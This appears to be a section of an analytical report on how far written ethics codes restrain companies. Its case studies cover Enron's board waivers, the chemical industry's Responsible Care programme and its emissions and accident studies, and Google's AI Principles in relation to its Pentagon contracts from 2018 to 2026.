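Nearly all the evidence on training comes from surveys. A 1994 study by the Ethics Resource Center, an American non-profit, found that introducing a code without other support made employees think worse of ethical conduct at their workplace, while a code supported by training and an ethics office made them think better of it. In a 2008 survey of 5,065 employees, Kaptein found that a code, training, monitoring, accountability policies and procedures for investigating problems were each directly related to less misconduct.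 Companies that pay for these measures probably differ from others in many ways, so it is hard to know how much training contributed to these results.

Reporting channels have the weakest support of the four. In the same survey, a telephone line for reporting problems was only indirectly related to misconduct. That may understate its value, because a good channel reveals more problems. Similarly, training could teach employees to recognise misconduct they used to overlook, which would increase the amount recorded in a survey.

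In 2004, Niklas Egels-Zandén interviewed 108 workers outside toy factories in China and found that the factories were deceiving inspectors and breaking the codes their Western customers imposed. When he returned in 2009 to the four factories still operating, their practices had moved much closer to the codes, which he attributed to more monitoring and greater outside pressure. Decoupling, the gap between formal policy and daily work, is therefore not necessarily permanent. But four factories are a small sample, and the worst factories may have been among those that closed.

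Even with inspection, codes seem to change some things more readily than others. Bartley and Egels-Zandén studied 192 Indonesian factories and found that codes improved compliance with health and safety standards but had no effect on union rights. Their explanations included the cost of the change and how far it challenged managers' control, which a union might reduce but a safety guard on a machine would not.

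More recently, Srirejeki (2023) reviewed research on codes, the example leaders set and the behaviour of colleagues, and concluded that evidence about corruption in particular was still limited.

### How Enron's board set aside its code

Enron, an American energy company, had a 64-page code of ethics when it went bankrupt in December 2001. The code barred employees from holding a stake in any business that dealt with Enron, unless they disclosed the stake in writing to the chairman and chief executive and that officer decided it did not harm the company.

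In 1999 Enron's chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, proposed to run private investment partnerships that would trade with the company. This was an obvious conflict of interest, because when Enron sold something to a partnership, Fastow's duty was to get a high price, but he would personally profit from a low one. The board still approved his role in the first partnership that June. In October it ratified a decision by the chairman's office that his role in a second, larger partnership would not harm Enron.

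The directors did set conditions, requiring two senior officers to review every deal and a board committee to review the deals once a year. An investigation led by William Powers, a law school dean who joined the board late in 2001, found that these checks had largely failed. Fastow made at least $30 million from the partnerships, and in little over a year, deals with them helped Enron overstate its earnings by almost $1 billion.

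The code allowed the exceptions that the board granted, which are usually described as waivers, so the directors could argue that they had followed it. The code had some effect, since Fastow had to ask permission and the board had to discuss the conflict. But the people who could grant an exception also had reason to want the deals, which made Enron's results look better. No independent party had to approve the exceptions, and shareholders learned about the arrangement only from obscure notes to the accounts. Such a rule mainly constrains people outside senior management, because senior executives can suspend it for one another.

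Congress and the stock exchanges later addressed part of this problem. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, listed companies must disclose whether they have a code of ethics for their senior financial officers and promptly report any waiver. The New York Stock Exchange lets only the board or one of its committees grant waivers to executives. That requirement would not have stopped Fastow, because Enron's board had approved his waiver. Prompt disclosure might have stopped him if investors had understood it.

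Kaptein and Schwartz cite a case study of Enron that concluded that culture matters more than codes. One case is not enough to establish this in general, but Enron shows that a long and specific code can fail when a company's leaders want an exception.

### Company policies on responsible AI

In 2024 and 2025, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) and the consulting firm McKinsey gathered some comparable evidence on AI policies by surveying business leaders in several regions, though not in China. Most of their questions were about how companies handle AI in general, so the results don't describe the leading developers in particular.

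Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows that the share of organisations with no responsible-AI policy fell from 24% to 11% in a year. Organisations' practices changed more slowly, with the average score rising from 2.0 to 2.3 on a four-point scale, where two means that a company is still integrating its practices and three means that all the necessary ones are in place. While 44% of organisations considered unintended actions by AI systems a relevant risk, only 29% were actively addressing it.

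When asked what their policies had achieved, 25% of respondents reported fewer AI incidents and 20% reported no significant impact. These answers have the same weakness as the older surveys in which managers judged their own codes. They are also hard to reconcile with the finding that only 8% of organisations reported any AI incident in either year. Some respondents may have been counting small errors, or guessing at incidents that the policy had prevented. Among the organisations that did report incidents, the share with three to five of them rose from 30% to 50%. Companies were probably using more AI and may have become better at noticing problems, so this rise doesn't mean the policies failed.

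Companies in the survey also reported which outside rules influenced their decisions about responsible AI. The EU's data protection law came first at 60%, and the EU's AI Act came next at 43%. Two voluntary standards with detailed management procedures, from the international standards body ISO and the US standards agency NIST, followed at 36% and 33%. The OECD's AI Principles, a list of broad values endorsed by governments, fell from 21% to 16%.

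## The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

Most studies of corporate codes rely on asking people how their own companies behave. Researchers have better data on Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's voluntary safety and environmental programme, because US law requires chemical plants to report their toxic emissions whether or not their owners are members.

### What members promised

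In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) cites polls in which the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another, so a company could not restore its reputation just by running its own plants well. Jennifer Nash, who has surveyed the environmental codes of US trade associations, notes that such codes appear in industries that the public and government see as unsafe or untrustworthy.

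The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now called the American Chemistry Council, launched Responsible Care in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. The programme had ten guiding principles and six codes, which together contained over 100 management practices. The codes covered emergencies and relations with neighbours, pollution, process safety, employee health, distribution, and how suppliers and customers handled chemicals.

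These codes specified what companies had to set up but not what results they had to achieve. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction" of waste and releases without giving an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could have met this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the results and sent them to the association. No outsider had to check the results. The association said it would expel companies that persistently ignored the programme, but it never expelled any. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." The weak enforcement was partly due to antitrust law, which restricts how far competitors may punish one another.

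The programme was still widely admired. By 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had adopted versions of it, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop. After the 2010 BP oil spill, a national commission recommended that offshore drillers create something similar.

### Members' emissions compared with everyone else's

Since 1987, American manufacturers with at least ten employees have had to report each plant's releases of listed toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency's Toxic Release Inventory, if they handle more than a set amount. The plants measure their own releases, which is a weakness, but the inventory began before Responsible Care and includes companies that never joined.

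King and Lenox used it to follow 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they owned roughly a third of the plants. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, using the size of spill that triggers an emergency response. This threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. They predicted each plant's emissions from its number of employees and line of business, and scored the plant by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

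Members' scores improved more slowly than non-members' between 1990 and 1996. The difference was statistically significant when King and Lenox compared all the firms with one another, but not when they allowed for permanent differences between firms, though the second test relied only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. They described the evidence of slower improvement as weak and found no evidence that members improved faster.

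King and Lenox also compared the years before and after the programme began. From 1990, non-members' yearly cuts in emissions were about 11 percentage points larger than before, while members' were only about 2 points larger. When King and Lenox analysed plants instead of firms, the increases were about 6 points for members and 13 for non-members. The gap was significant in every version of the analysis, including those that allowed for permanent differences. However, the "before" period was only three years long.

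Toxicity-weighted emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the decade, so an account of members alone could have made Responsible Care look very successful. The same caution applies to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care® Environmental Performance By The Numbers*, which lists a 39% reduction in the intensity of sulphur oxide emissions and a 6% reduction in hazardous air pollutants. A reader would need the figures for similar companies outside the programme to know what it contributed.

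Members' slow progress can be read more favourably. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn the attention of campaigners and regulators to companies that had not joined, which then cleaned up faster. If so, Responsible Care reduced pollution, but mostly at non-members' plants. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

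### Correcting for who joined

Companies that joined Responsible Care were already larger and better known than those that did not, and tended to work in dirtier parts of the industry. Their plants also emitted more than similar plants in the same line of business. If these companies would also have found it hardest to cut emissions without the programme, a simple comparison with non-members would make the programme look less effective than it was.

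Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, addressed this with instrumental variables. An instrumental variable here is something that makes a company more likely to join the programme but does not otherwise affect pollution at the plant under study. In their example, local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. This makes joining Responsible Care cheaper or more attractive for Dow, and if Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana also comes under the programme. But the pressure in New Jersey gives Dow no direct reason to cut emissions in Louisiana. If plants like the one in Louisiana then become cleaner or dirtier than similar plants elsewhere, the programme is a plausible cause. They also used as instruments a company's membership of the trade association before Responsible Care existed, and the share of other plants in the same line of business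 that belonged to the programme.

The final version of the study, published in 2013, covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with an equivalent plant outside the programme. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of typical reductions.

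That number is less certain than it looks. In an earlier draft with fewer plants, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated the average effect on air pollution per employee at between a 2% fall and a 12% rise, a range that includes no effect. Only some versions of their analysis showed a significant increase, of 7–9%. In the draft's unadjusted data, members' pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year, compared with 2.6% for non-members. The adjusted result probably looks so different because members started with much more pollution, and the statistical model compares plants that polluted similarly in the previous year.

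The method also depends on assumptions that nobody can fully test. If Dow's engineers in Louisiana copied what their colleagues did in New Jersey, the Louisiana plant would get cleaner for reasons unrelated to Responsible Care. That would make the programme look more effective than it was, so it can't explain an increase in pollution. A bigger worry is that companies in a lobbying group since before 1989 may have differed from the rest in ways that affected their later emissions.

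Overall, the evidence that Responsible Care failed to reduce members' emissions is fairly good. The evidence that it increased them is weaker.

### Why polluters wanted to join

Economists call it adverse selection when a scheme attracts the participants it would do better without. In the earlier signalling example, the pledge was useful to outsiders because only the careful firm found it worth signing. Responsible Care seems to have done nearly the opposite, appealing more to less careful firms.

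Membership was a kind of insurance, because a company sued after an accident could say that it had followed the industry's accepted practices. This is worth most to the companies most likely to have accidents. Suppose membership costs 3 in fees and paperwork, and removes a tenth of the losses a company expects from lawsuits, inspectors and protesters. A dirty company that expects to lose 50 would save 5 and join, while a clean company that expects to lose 10 would save only 1 and stay out.

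Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does voluntary self-regulation provide regulatory relief?*, found that members received fewer planned inspections from the federal workplace safety agency than non-members, and possibly more lenient ones. Planned inspections are not triggered by a plant's current performance, so a company could gain from membership without being any safer than its competitors.

Joining the programme relieved a company of some of the pressure that might otherwise have made it clean up, and nobody checked whether it did the work. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, calls this moral hazard, as when people with insurance take more risks. Companies outside the programme could free ride too, since any improvement in the industry's reputation also helped them.

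Lenox argues that responsible companies put up with this because a few large firms, such as Dow and DuPont, had so much to lose from the industry's bad name that improving it was worthwhile even if others contributed nothing. Those firms may have got the benefit they wanted. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that one chemical company's accident did more harm to other companies after a major crisis in the industry, and less once the programme existed. King and Lenox had noted that a trade association can protect its members by changing how the public sees a problem, without changing the problem itself. Fishermen who agree to limit their catch cannot do this, because their incomes depend on how many fish are left.

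### A better result on accidents

Responsible Care also required members to prevent accidents, and this requirement may have worked. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran examined 304 accidents between 1988 and 2001 that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. Members' plants had about 1.6 of these accidents a year for every 100 plants, compared with 1.1 at other plants. But after correcting for which companies joined, the researchers estimated that members would have had 4.3 without the programme. By this estimate, the programme prevented about 3 accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69%.

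This estimate is significant only at the 10% level, a weaker standard than usual, and it implies that without the programme, members would have had almost four times as many accidents as non-members. Members ran larger and more polluting plants, which could explain part of that gap, but it is still large. When the researchers matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, the reduction was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The direction of the effect is therefore more believable than its size.

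Finger and Gamper-Rabindran have a plausible explanation for why accidents might fall when pollution did not. Explosions cost the company money, and workers want to avoid them too. Managers can often reduce the risk by paying more attention, and the programme gave them reasons to. Chief executives had to sign the annual reports, and those from leading firms pressed less diligent ones at quarterly meetings. But cutting emissions often meant buying new equipment, and a company might gain little from reducing chemicals that the law did not limit.

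### What outside audits added

Independent audits are the obvious remedy for a code that nobody checks. The association had offered voluntary reviews by other members since 1996, and in 2002 it announced that it would require every member to be certified by independent auditors. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported Lenox's criticisms that October, and the industry replied that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. Certification officially began in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits.

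*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared changes in emissions at members' plants with changes at other chemical plants, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no discernible effect of certification. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) used the same approach for accidents at 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on their frequency or severity. Serious accidents are rare, so this study could easily have missed a modest improvement.

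One likely reason for these results is that auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting environmental goals, measuring progress and correcting mistakes, but did not require any particular level of emissions. Another is that by 2002 auditors were often checking that companies did things the law already required. According to *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), an early draft of the emissions study, government rules covered 75% of the programme's original activities by then, up from 13% in 1988.

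Studies of ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management that also relies on independent auditors, are more encouraging but don't agree with one another. Vidovic and colleagues summarise them in the draft:

- Potoski and Prakash (2005) and Toffel (2006) compared certified with uncertified facilities over time, using different methods, and both found that certified facilities reduced their pollution more. Vidovic and colleagues consider these the two most systematic studies.
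- Russo (2009) found lower emissions among early adopters, and emissions that kept falling the longer a facility held its certificate.
- King and colleagues (2005) found a weak *negative* effect on improvement in emissions. In their view, a certificate mainly tells outsiders that a company is working on its management system.
- Several older studies reported large benefits, but relied on questionnaires, in some cases probably answered by the same managers who had chosen to seek certification.

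The association modelled its certification on ISO 14001, so it is surprising that only ISO 14001 seems to help. Part of the explanation may be that facilities choose whether to seek an ISO 14001 certificate, whereas Responsible Care imposed certification on all its members at once. Managers already planning to cut pollution may be more likely to volunteer for an audit. Potoski, Prakash and Toffel tried to allow for this, but doing so completely is hard. The Responsible Care studies, which found no improvement, have less of this problem.

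### Expulsion and the threat of regulation

An association can also expel members that break its rules. Lenox describes a study with Nash that compared four trade-association programmes, using a sample of over 4,000 American firms in the chemical, textile, and pulp and paper industries. Dirtier firms were more likely to join at least one of the programmes, while cleaner firms were more likely to join another. Only the programmes that avoided attracting polluters had a history of expelling members.

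Lenox presents the link with expulsion as speculation, which is fair because four programmes can differ in many other ways. The finding also covers only who joined, not what they did afterwards. A programme that expels offenders may end up with clean members because dirty companies stay away, without making any company cleaner. Customers and regulators could still correctly take membership as a sign that a company was clean, which they could not do with Responsible Care.

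Government pressure may matter more than anything an industry association can do by itself. King and Lenox contrast the chemical industry with nuclear power, whose companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect their plants. Joseph Rees, who wrote a detailed study of the institute, judged it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. Twice, the institute gave its assessment of a plant to the federal nuclear regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. Nuclear power also had fewer companies and less competition, so the regulator may not be the only reason for the institute's success. The Criminology Research Council's *Policing pollution*, an Australian study of Responsible Care, makes the similar point that most firms may comply voluntarily only if someone forces the remaining few to comply.

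Better information about companies can put pressure on them even if it gives no one the power to punish them. According to The Society Pages, a sociology website, Sharkey and Bromley studied thousands of public companies and found that companies were more likely to cut their toxic emissions when an independent agency rated more of their competitors. The effect depended on how competitive the industry was and how closely regulators watched it. This evidence suggests that the safety agency was unwise to make fewer planned inspections of Responsible Care members, whose own association was not checking them closely. Li and Khanna found that members were no less likely than other companies to be inspected overall, but planned inspections are more stringent than other kinds, so members still received less attention from the regulator.

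In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says effective programmes rely on impartial checks and on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation. King also cites a federal report that said research by King and Lenox had helped Responsible Care achieve its promise. That research may have helped bring about the audits, but the later studies give little reason to think the audits reduced emissions or accidents.

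### Why nobody can repeat these studies on AI companies

King and Lenox wrote that research like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries, and AI is one of them. AI has no register in which every developer, whether or not it has signed a pledge, reports the same measure of harm each year. Developers publish test results, but they choose many of the tests themselves, and they replace their models so often that one company's record is hard to follow over time.

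Researchers studying AI also lack a good comparison group. Only about one in ten of the firms in King and Lenox's sample belonged to Responsible Care, so there were plenty of non-members to compare them with. Only a few companies build the most capable AI models, and most of them published similar promises within a few years of one another. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger chose the chemical industry partly to avoid this problem, because in other concentrated industries nearly all the firms tend to adopt a programme at the same time.

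Even a register would miss some of the most important information. King and Lenox decided against judging companies by their accidents because accidents are too rare to say much about any one firm from them. The disasters that AI safety frameworks are meant to prevent, such as a terrorist making a biological weapon with a model's help, should be rarer still. A developer could ignore its framework for years without anything going visibly wrong.

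The two industries' incentives are easier to compare than their data. An AI company loses money if someone steals its models, just as a chemical company does if its plant explodes, so it has a financial reason to keep a promise to improve security. A promise to delay a profitable model because of risks to other people is more like a promise to cut unregulated emissions. The record of Responsible Care suggests that companies are much less likely to keep such promises unless an outside body can enforce them.

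## Google's AI Principles since 2018

No outside body enforces Google's AI Principles. For a few years, Google's own employees came close to enforcing them. The company's dealings with the Pentagon show how it acted while employees had that power and after they had lost much of it.

### Project Maven came first

In September 2017 Google signed an 18-month contract with the US Defense Department for Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. According to Bloomberg's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018), the deal was part of an effort by Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, to break into a government market that Amazon and Microsoft dominated.

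Most staff outside the cloud division learned of the contract only in February 2018. Greene at one point told them it was worth $9 million. Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018) cites later reports that Google expected $15 million, growing to as much as $250 million. Nine engineers refused to build an "air gap," a security tool that physically separates a customer's computers from others on a network and would have helped Google win sensitive military work. Colleagues credited the nine with setting off the larger protests.

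In an open letter published on 4 April, employees demanded that Google cancel Maven and "draft, publicize and enforce" a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology (reproduced in South Asia Citizens Wire, *We believe that Google should not be in the business of war*, 2018). More than 4,000 people, roughly 5% of full-time staff, eventually signed, and at least a dozen resigned.

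Fortune (2018) reported that by mid-April Greene had told a staff meeting that Google was drafting ethical principles and would not take on more work like Maven until it had them. On 1 June she told cloud staff that Google would let the contract lapse in March 2019. Google published the principles on 7 June.

Google decided to drop Project Maven six days before it published its principles, but several weeks after managers had begun writing them. The unpublished draft could in theory have persuaded them to drop the project, but press reports at the time gave other reasons. Greene said the backlash had been bad for the company, according to Android Authority's *Google to end controversial military AI work after employee backlash* (2018). *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees* (Wakabayashi and Shane, 2018) reported that Google hoped to head off a rebellion. The employees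 had asked Google both to cancel the project and to adopt a policy, so their protest is the most likely cause of both.

The principles might not have ruled out Maven. According to Fortune (2018), Google maintained that its software only flagged images for people to review and was for "non-offensive uses only." The company also planned to continue the contract for nine months after publishing the principles.

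### What the text ruled out

Google set out seven objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias, and called them concrete standards that would affect its business decisions. It then listed four kinds of AI application that it would not design or deploy:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm, although Google could accept a material risk of harm if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed it;
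- weapons, and other technologies whose principal purpose or implementation is to injure people or directly facilitate injury;
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms;
- technologies meant for something that conflicts with human rights or with generally recognised principles of international law.

This was much less than the employees had asked for. Google said it would continue to work with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. When judging a possible use, it would also consider whether it was supplying a general-purpose tool or a custom one. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) criticised the wording on the day it came out. Software that guides a missile clearly falls under the ban on weapons, but a cloud service that stores drone footage is harder to classify,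 because injuring people is not its principal purpose even if it helps somebody do so.

### The JEDI withdrawal

The first large test came on 8 October 2018, when Google announced that it would not bid for the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. Google explained that it could not be sure the work would align with its AI Principles, and that parts of the contract required government certifications it did not have (quoted in Fox Business, *Google pulls out of race for billion dollar Pentagon defense contract*).

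Google's withdrawal from JEDI would be much stronger evidence that a written principle can cost a company money if its AI principles had been the only reason. Google also lacked the certificates needed for sensitive or classified data, which Amazon and Microsoft already had. Without measures such as the air gap, it would have struggled to win portions of the contract. It also disliked the Pentagon's plan to choose a single winner. If several companies had been able to share the contract, Google said, it would have submitted "a compelling solution for portions of it," according to Android Central's *Google withdraws its bid for Pentagon's $10 billion cloud contract*.

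Employees may have influenced both official reasons, since they had pushed for the principles and engineers had refused to build the air gap, a feature Google needed for secure government work. But the refusal can't have been decisive by itself, because the air gap was not very difficult technically and Google could have found other people to build it.

In 2021 the Pentagon replaced JEDI with the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC), which was open to several suppliers, and Google decided to compete. TechRadar's *Google's military cloud deal is still ruffling feathers internally* reported that more than 1,000 employees wanted managers to explain how the new contract differed from the one Google had turned down. Thomas Kurian, who had succeeded Greene, wrote that Google would follow the processes it had developed around its AI Principles, according to GovCon Wire's *Google Cloud Eyes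 Participation in DOD Enterprise Cloud Program*. Google later won a share of the $9 billion contract.

The ban on weapons was the same in 2021 as in 2018, so it can't explain why Google's answer changed. A defender of Google could reply that a sole supplier must do whatever the customer needs, whereas one of several suppliers can decline a particular task. That distinction is reasonable, and a list of JWCC tasks that Google had declined would support it. Without such a list, the commercial explanation is at least as good.

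### The advisory council and Project Nimbus

In March 2019 Google appointed eight outsiders to an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to consider difficult questions arising under the principles. It dissolved the council nine days later. More than 2,000 employees had signed a petition to remove one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her positions on transgender people and immigration. Another member had already withdrawn. Google said the council could not work as intended in the current environment.

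Google was also avoiding another public fight with its staff, and it could have replaced the disputed member instead of abolishing the council. The principles didn't require Google to take outside advice, so it broke no written promise. Still, the episode shows a weakness of relying on employees to enforce written principles. They can force managers to abandon a plan but can't easily make them replace it with a better one, and Google was left without an independent council to examine its later contracts.

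Two years later Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. Google has said the contract is not aimed at highly sensitive, classified or military work relevant to weapons or intelligence services. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) describes the contract as supplying advanced AI tools to Israel's military and leading weapons manufacturers.

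These accounts could both be true, because armies and weapons manufacturers also do routine work such as payroll and email. The 2018 text allowed for both, since it banned technologies by their purpose and did not name any customers that Google would refuse. Nobody could tell whether Google kept to it without seeing how customers used the tools, and the contract's value gave Google an obvious reason not to check closely.

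Google's treatment of protesters had also changed. Managers responded to the Maven dispute by holding staff meetings and promising new principles. In April 2024, after sit-ins against Nimbus, the company fired dozens of employees.

### The 2025 revision

*Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025) reports that all four prohibitions were still on Google's website on 30 January 2025. Google removed them on 4 February. In the new version, it instead promised "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" (*Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons*, Jersey Evening Post, 2025) and kept a reference to international law and human rights.

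Google justified the change in a blog post whose authors included Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory. According to *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025), they argued that democracies should lead in AI development and pointed to global competition and a more complex geopolitical landscape. Someone who believes that an authoritarian government will otherwise have better military AI could sincerely conclude that the 2018 list was a mistake.

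Google may have had other motives. AFP's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that the change came weeks after Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, attended President Trump's inauguration. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023, was very disappointed. He guessed that the company feared ill-treatment by the administration if it refused to make weapons, but he had no inside information. *Google revises AI principles lifting ban on weapons and surveillance applications* points out that the pledge had also set Google apart from Amazon and Microsoft, so dropping it removed a disadvantage in bidding for military work. In *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, accused Google of breaking its promise.

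In an interview, Hassabis denied that the principles had changed, saying that their fundamental point had always been that benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm. The 2018 text applied that test to the first of its four prohibitions, on overall harm, but not to the ban on weapons, so Google could not have justified a weapon by showing that it would do more good than harm. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026), Alex Turner, a former DeepMind researcher, describes pointing out the contradiction to colleagues on an internal channel, where many expressed their disappointment. He also objects that a commitment to decide each case on its merits is not a principle, because nobody can violate it.

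### What Google did next

Later in 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with several AI companies, including Google. In December Google became the first AI supplier on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, according to the newsletter Memorandum.

Google then turned down a military project even though it had deleted its ban on weapons a year earlier. It had entered a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, and its submission was among the successful ones, but it withdrew on 11 February 2026. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reported that Google officially cited "resourcing," but that internal records showed the decision followed an ethics review. BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms* reported that a spokesperson also said Google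 wanted to focus on projects where its models were most effective.

The timing does not prove that the review caused the withdrawal. Still, the case is the reverse of JEDI, in which Google publicly cited its principles and also had a commercial reason to leave. If the review did decide the matter, reviewers at Google could still stop a weapons project without a published list that required it, though it helped that this one was easy to recognise as a weapons project.

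The contract Google signed on 27 April 2026 was much broader. According to Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026), it lets the Pentagon use Google's AI on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose." The parties agreed that the system "should not be used for" autonomous weapons or mass surveillance within the United States without proper human oversight and control. But Google can't veto lawful decisions, and it must help adjust its safety settings when the government asks. In Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026), legal experts doubted that the limits were enforceable and thought them weaker than those in OpenAI's contract.

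Google told Reuters that supplying its commercial models on standard industry terms was a responsible way to support national security. *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a BBC investigation, reports that in October 2026 Google still said it follows its AI Principles when it reviews government contracts. That may well be true of the current principles, which call for human oversight but do not exclude weapons.

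The 2018 principles might not have clearly prohibited this contract either, because Gemini, Google's family of AI models, is a general-purpose tool. The standard Google applied to JEDI would have been harder to meet, since Google said then that it could not be assured the work would align with its principles. In 2026 it agreed to uses that it could not veto and, in many cases, could not observe. More than 580 employees made a similar point in a letter to Pichai. According to The Next Web's summary, they wrote that Google can't monitor what its AI is doing on air-gapped classified networks. In 2018, engineers had refused to build an air gap for Google.

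### Why the employees lost in 2026

| | Project Maven, 2018 | Classified contract, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures on the main letter | More than 4,000 | About 600 before signing, about 1,000 a week later |
| Resignations | At least a dozen before Google gave way | Several, after Google had signed |
| Google's response | Let the contract lapse and published principles | Kept the contract and told staff it "proudly" works with the military |

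Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, said layoffs had weakened tech workers. She also said Google had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after 2018, which made organising harder. Some staff didn't know about the 2026 letter, let alone the contract. Google could also point out that OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms, while the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk for refusing them.

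Turner tried to offset the employees' smaller numbers by focusing on a few people Google could hardly replace. In 2018 Jeff Dean, now Google's chief scientist, had signed a public pledge not to participate in or support the development of lethal autonomous weapons, as had Hassabis and DeepMind itself. Turner gathered about 250 signatures on a petition asking Dean to stop any deal that crossed basic limits, and wrote a 25-page proposal for binding contract terms and an internal review body. Hassabis referred the proposal to two senior policy staff, who never gave Turner an assessment.

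Dean signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. The brief seems to have had some effect. Officials were already wary of Google because it had dropped Maven, and a New York Times report that Turner quotes said the brief added to their concerns. Google signed its Pentagon contract anyway, and Dean stayed. Turner infers from the contract's weak terms that Dean probably never threatened to leave. But Turner deliberately leaves out most private conversations, and Dean may have objected privately and lost.

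More people left after the deal. Collins (2026), in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*, reported a director's departure in June. Two DeepMind researchers, Sofia Liguori and Andreas Kirsch, resigned in October. Google has not cancelled the contract.

### Did the principles restrain Google?

On one reading, the principles restrained Google for almost seven years. It published no plans to build weapons in that time, cited the principles when it gave up JEDI, and deleted the prohibitions before signing its 2025 and 2026 military AI agreements. The deletion is probably the best evidence for this view. Google must have expected bad publicity, and it would be strange to accept that just to remove words that had no effect on anyone. But Google may have deleted them to please a new administration. In that case, the deletion shows that the words mattered to outsiders without showing that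 they had changed Google's decisions.

The other reading is that the text recorded what employees could force managers to accept in 2018, and that Google dropped it once employees lost that power. This better fits the origin of the principles and the outcome in 2026. It also explains why military cloud work grew while the prohibitions were still in place. It explains the drone contest less well, since Google withdrew before the press reported its entry, when employees had little leverage. Managers may have feared a leak, or the reviewers may have thought the project was wrong.

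Timing can't show whether the text or employee power held Google back, because the government, the technology and competitors' behaviour all changed within a couple of years of one another. If the text alone had held Google back, weapons work should have appeared soon after February 2025 and not before. If employee power had held it back, the change should have followed the layoffs and the new limits on internal discussion.

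On the public evidence, employee pressure explains the Maven decision, and the principles had at most a modest additional effect on what Google sold to armed forces. Google's internal review records from 2018 to 2025 would be much more informative, especially on profitable military proposals that most staff never heard about. If reviewers cited the weapons ban when rejecting such proposals, and approved similar ones after Google removed the ban, then the ban had some effect on their decisions. If Google dropped only the projects that had leaked, then employee pressure was the cause.

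## Company limits on selling face recognition to police

A promise not to sell face recognition to police departments is easier to apply than a promise not to build weapons, because it names a product and a kind of customer. A weapons promise leaves a seller of general-purpose software plenty of room for argument. In 2019 and 2020, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Axon (the dominant American supplier of police body cameras) published limits of roughly the first kind, but each covered less than the headlines suggested.

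### Accuracy studies, new laws and the protests of 2020

Police mostly use face recognition to compare one face with a stored list of people. The software scores how closely the face resembles each person on the list and reports a match when a score passes a chosen threshold. With a lower threshold, the software flags more wanted people but also more innocent ones.

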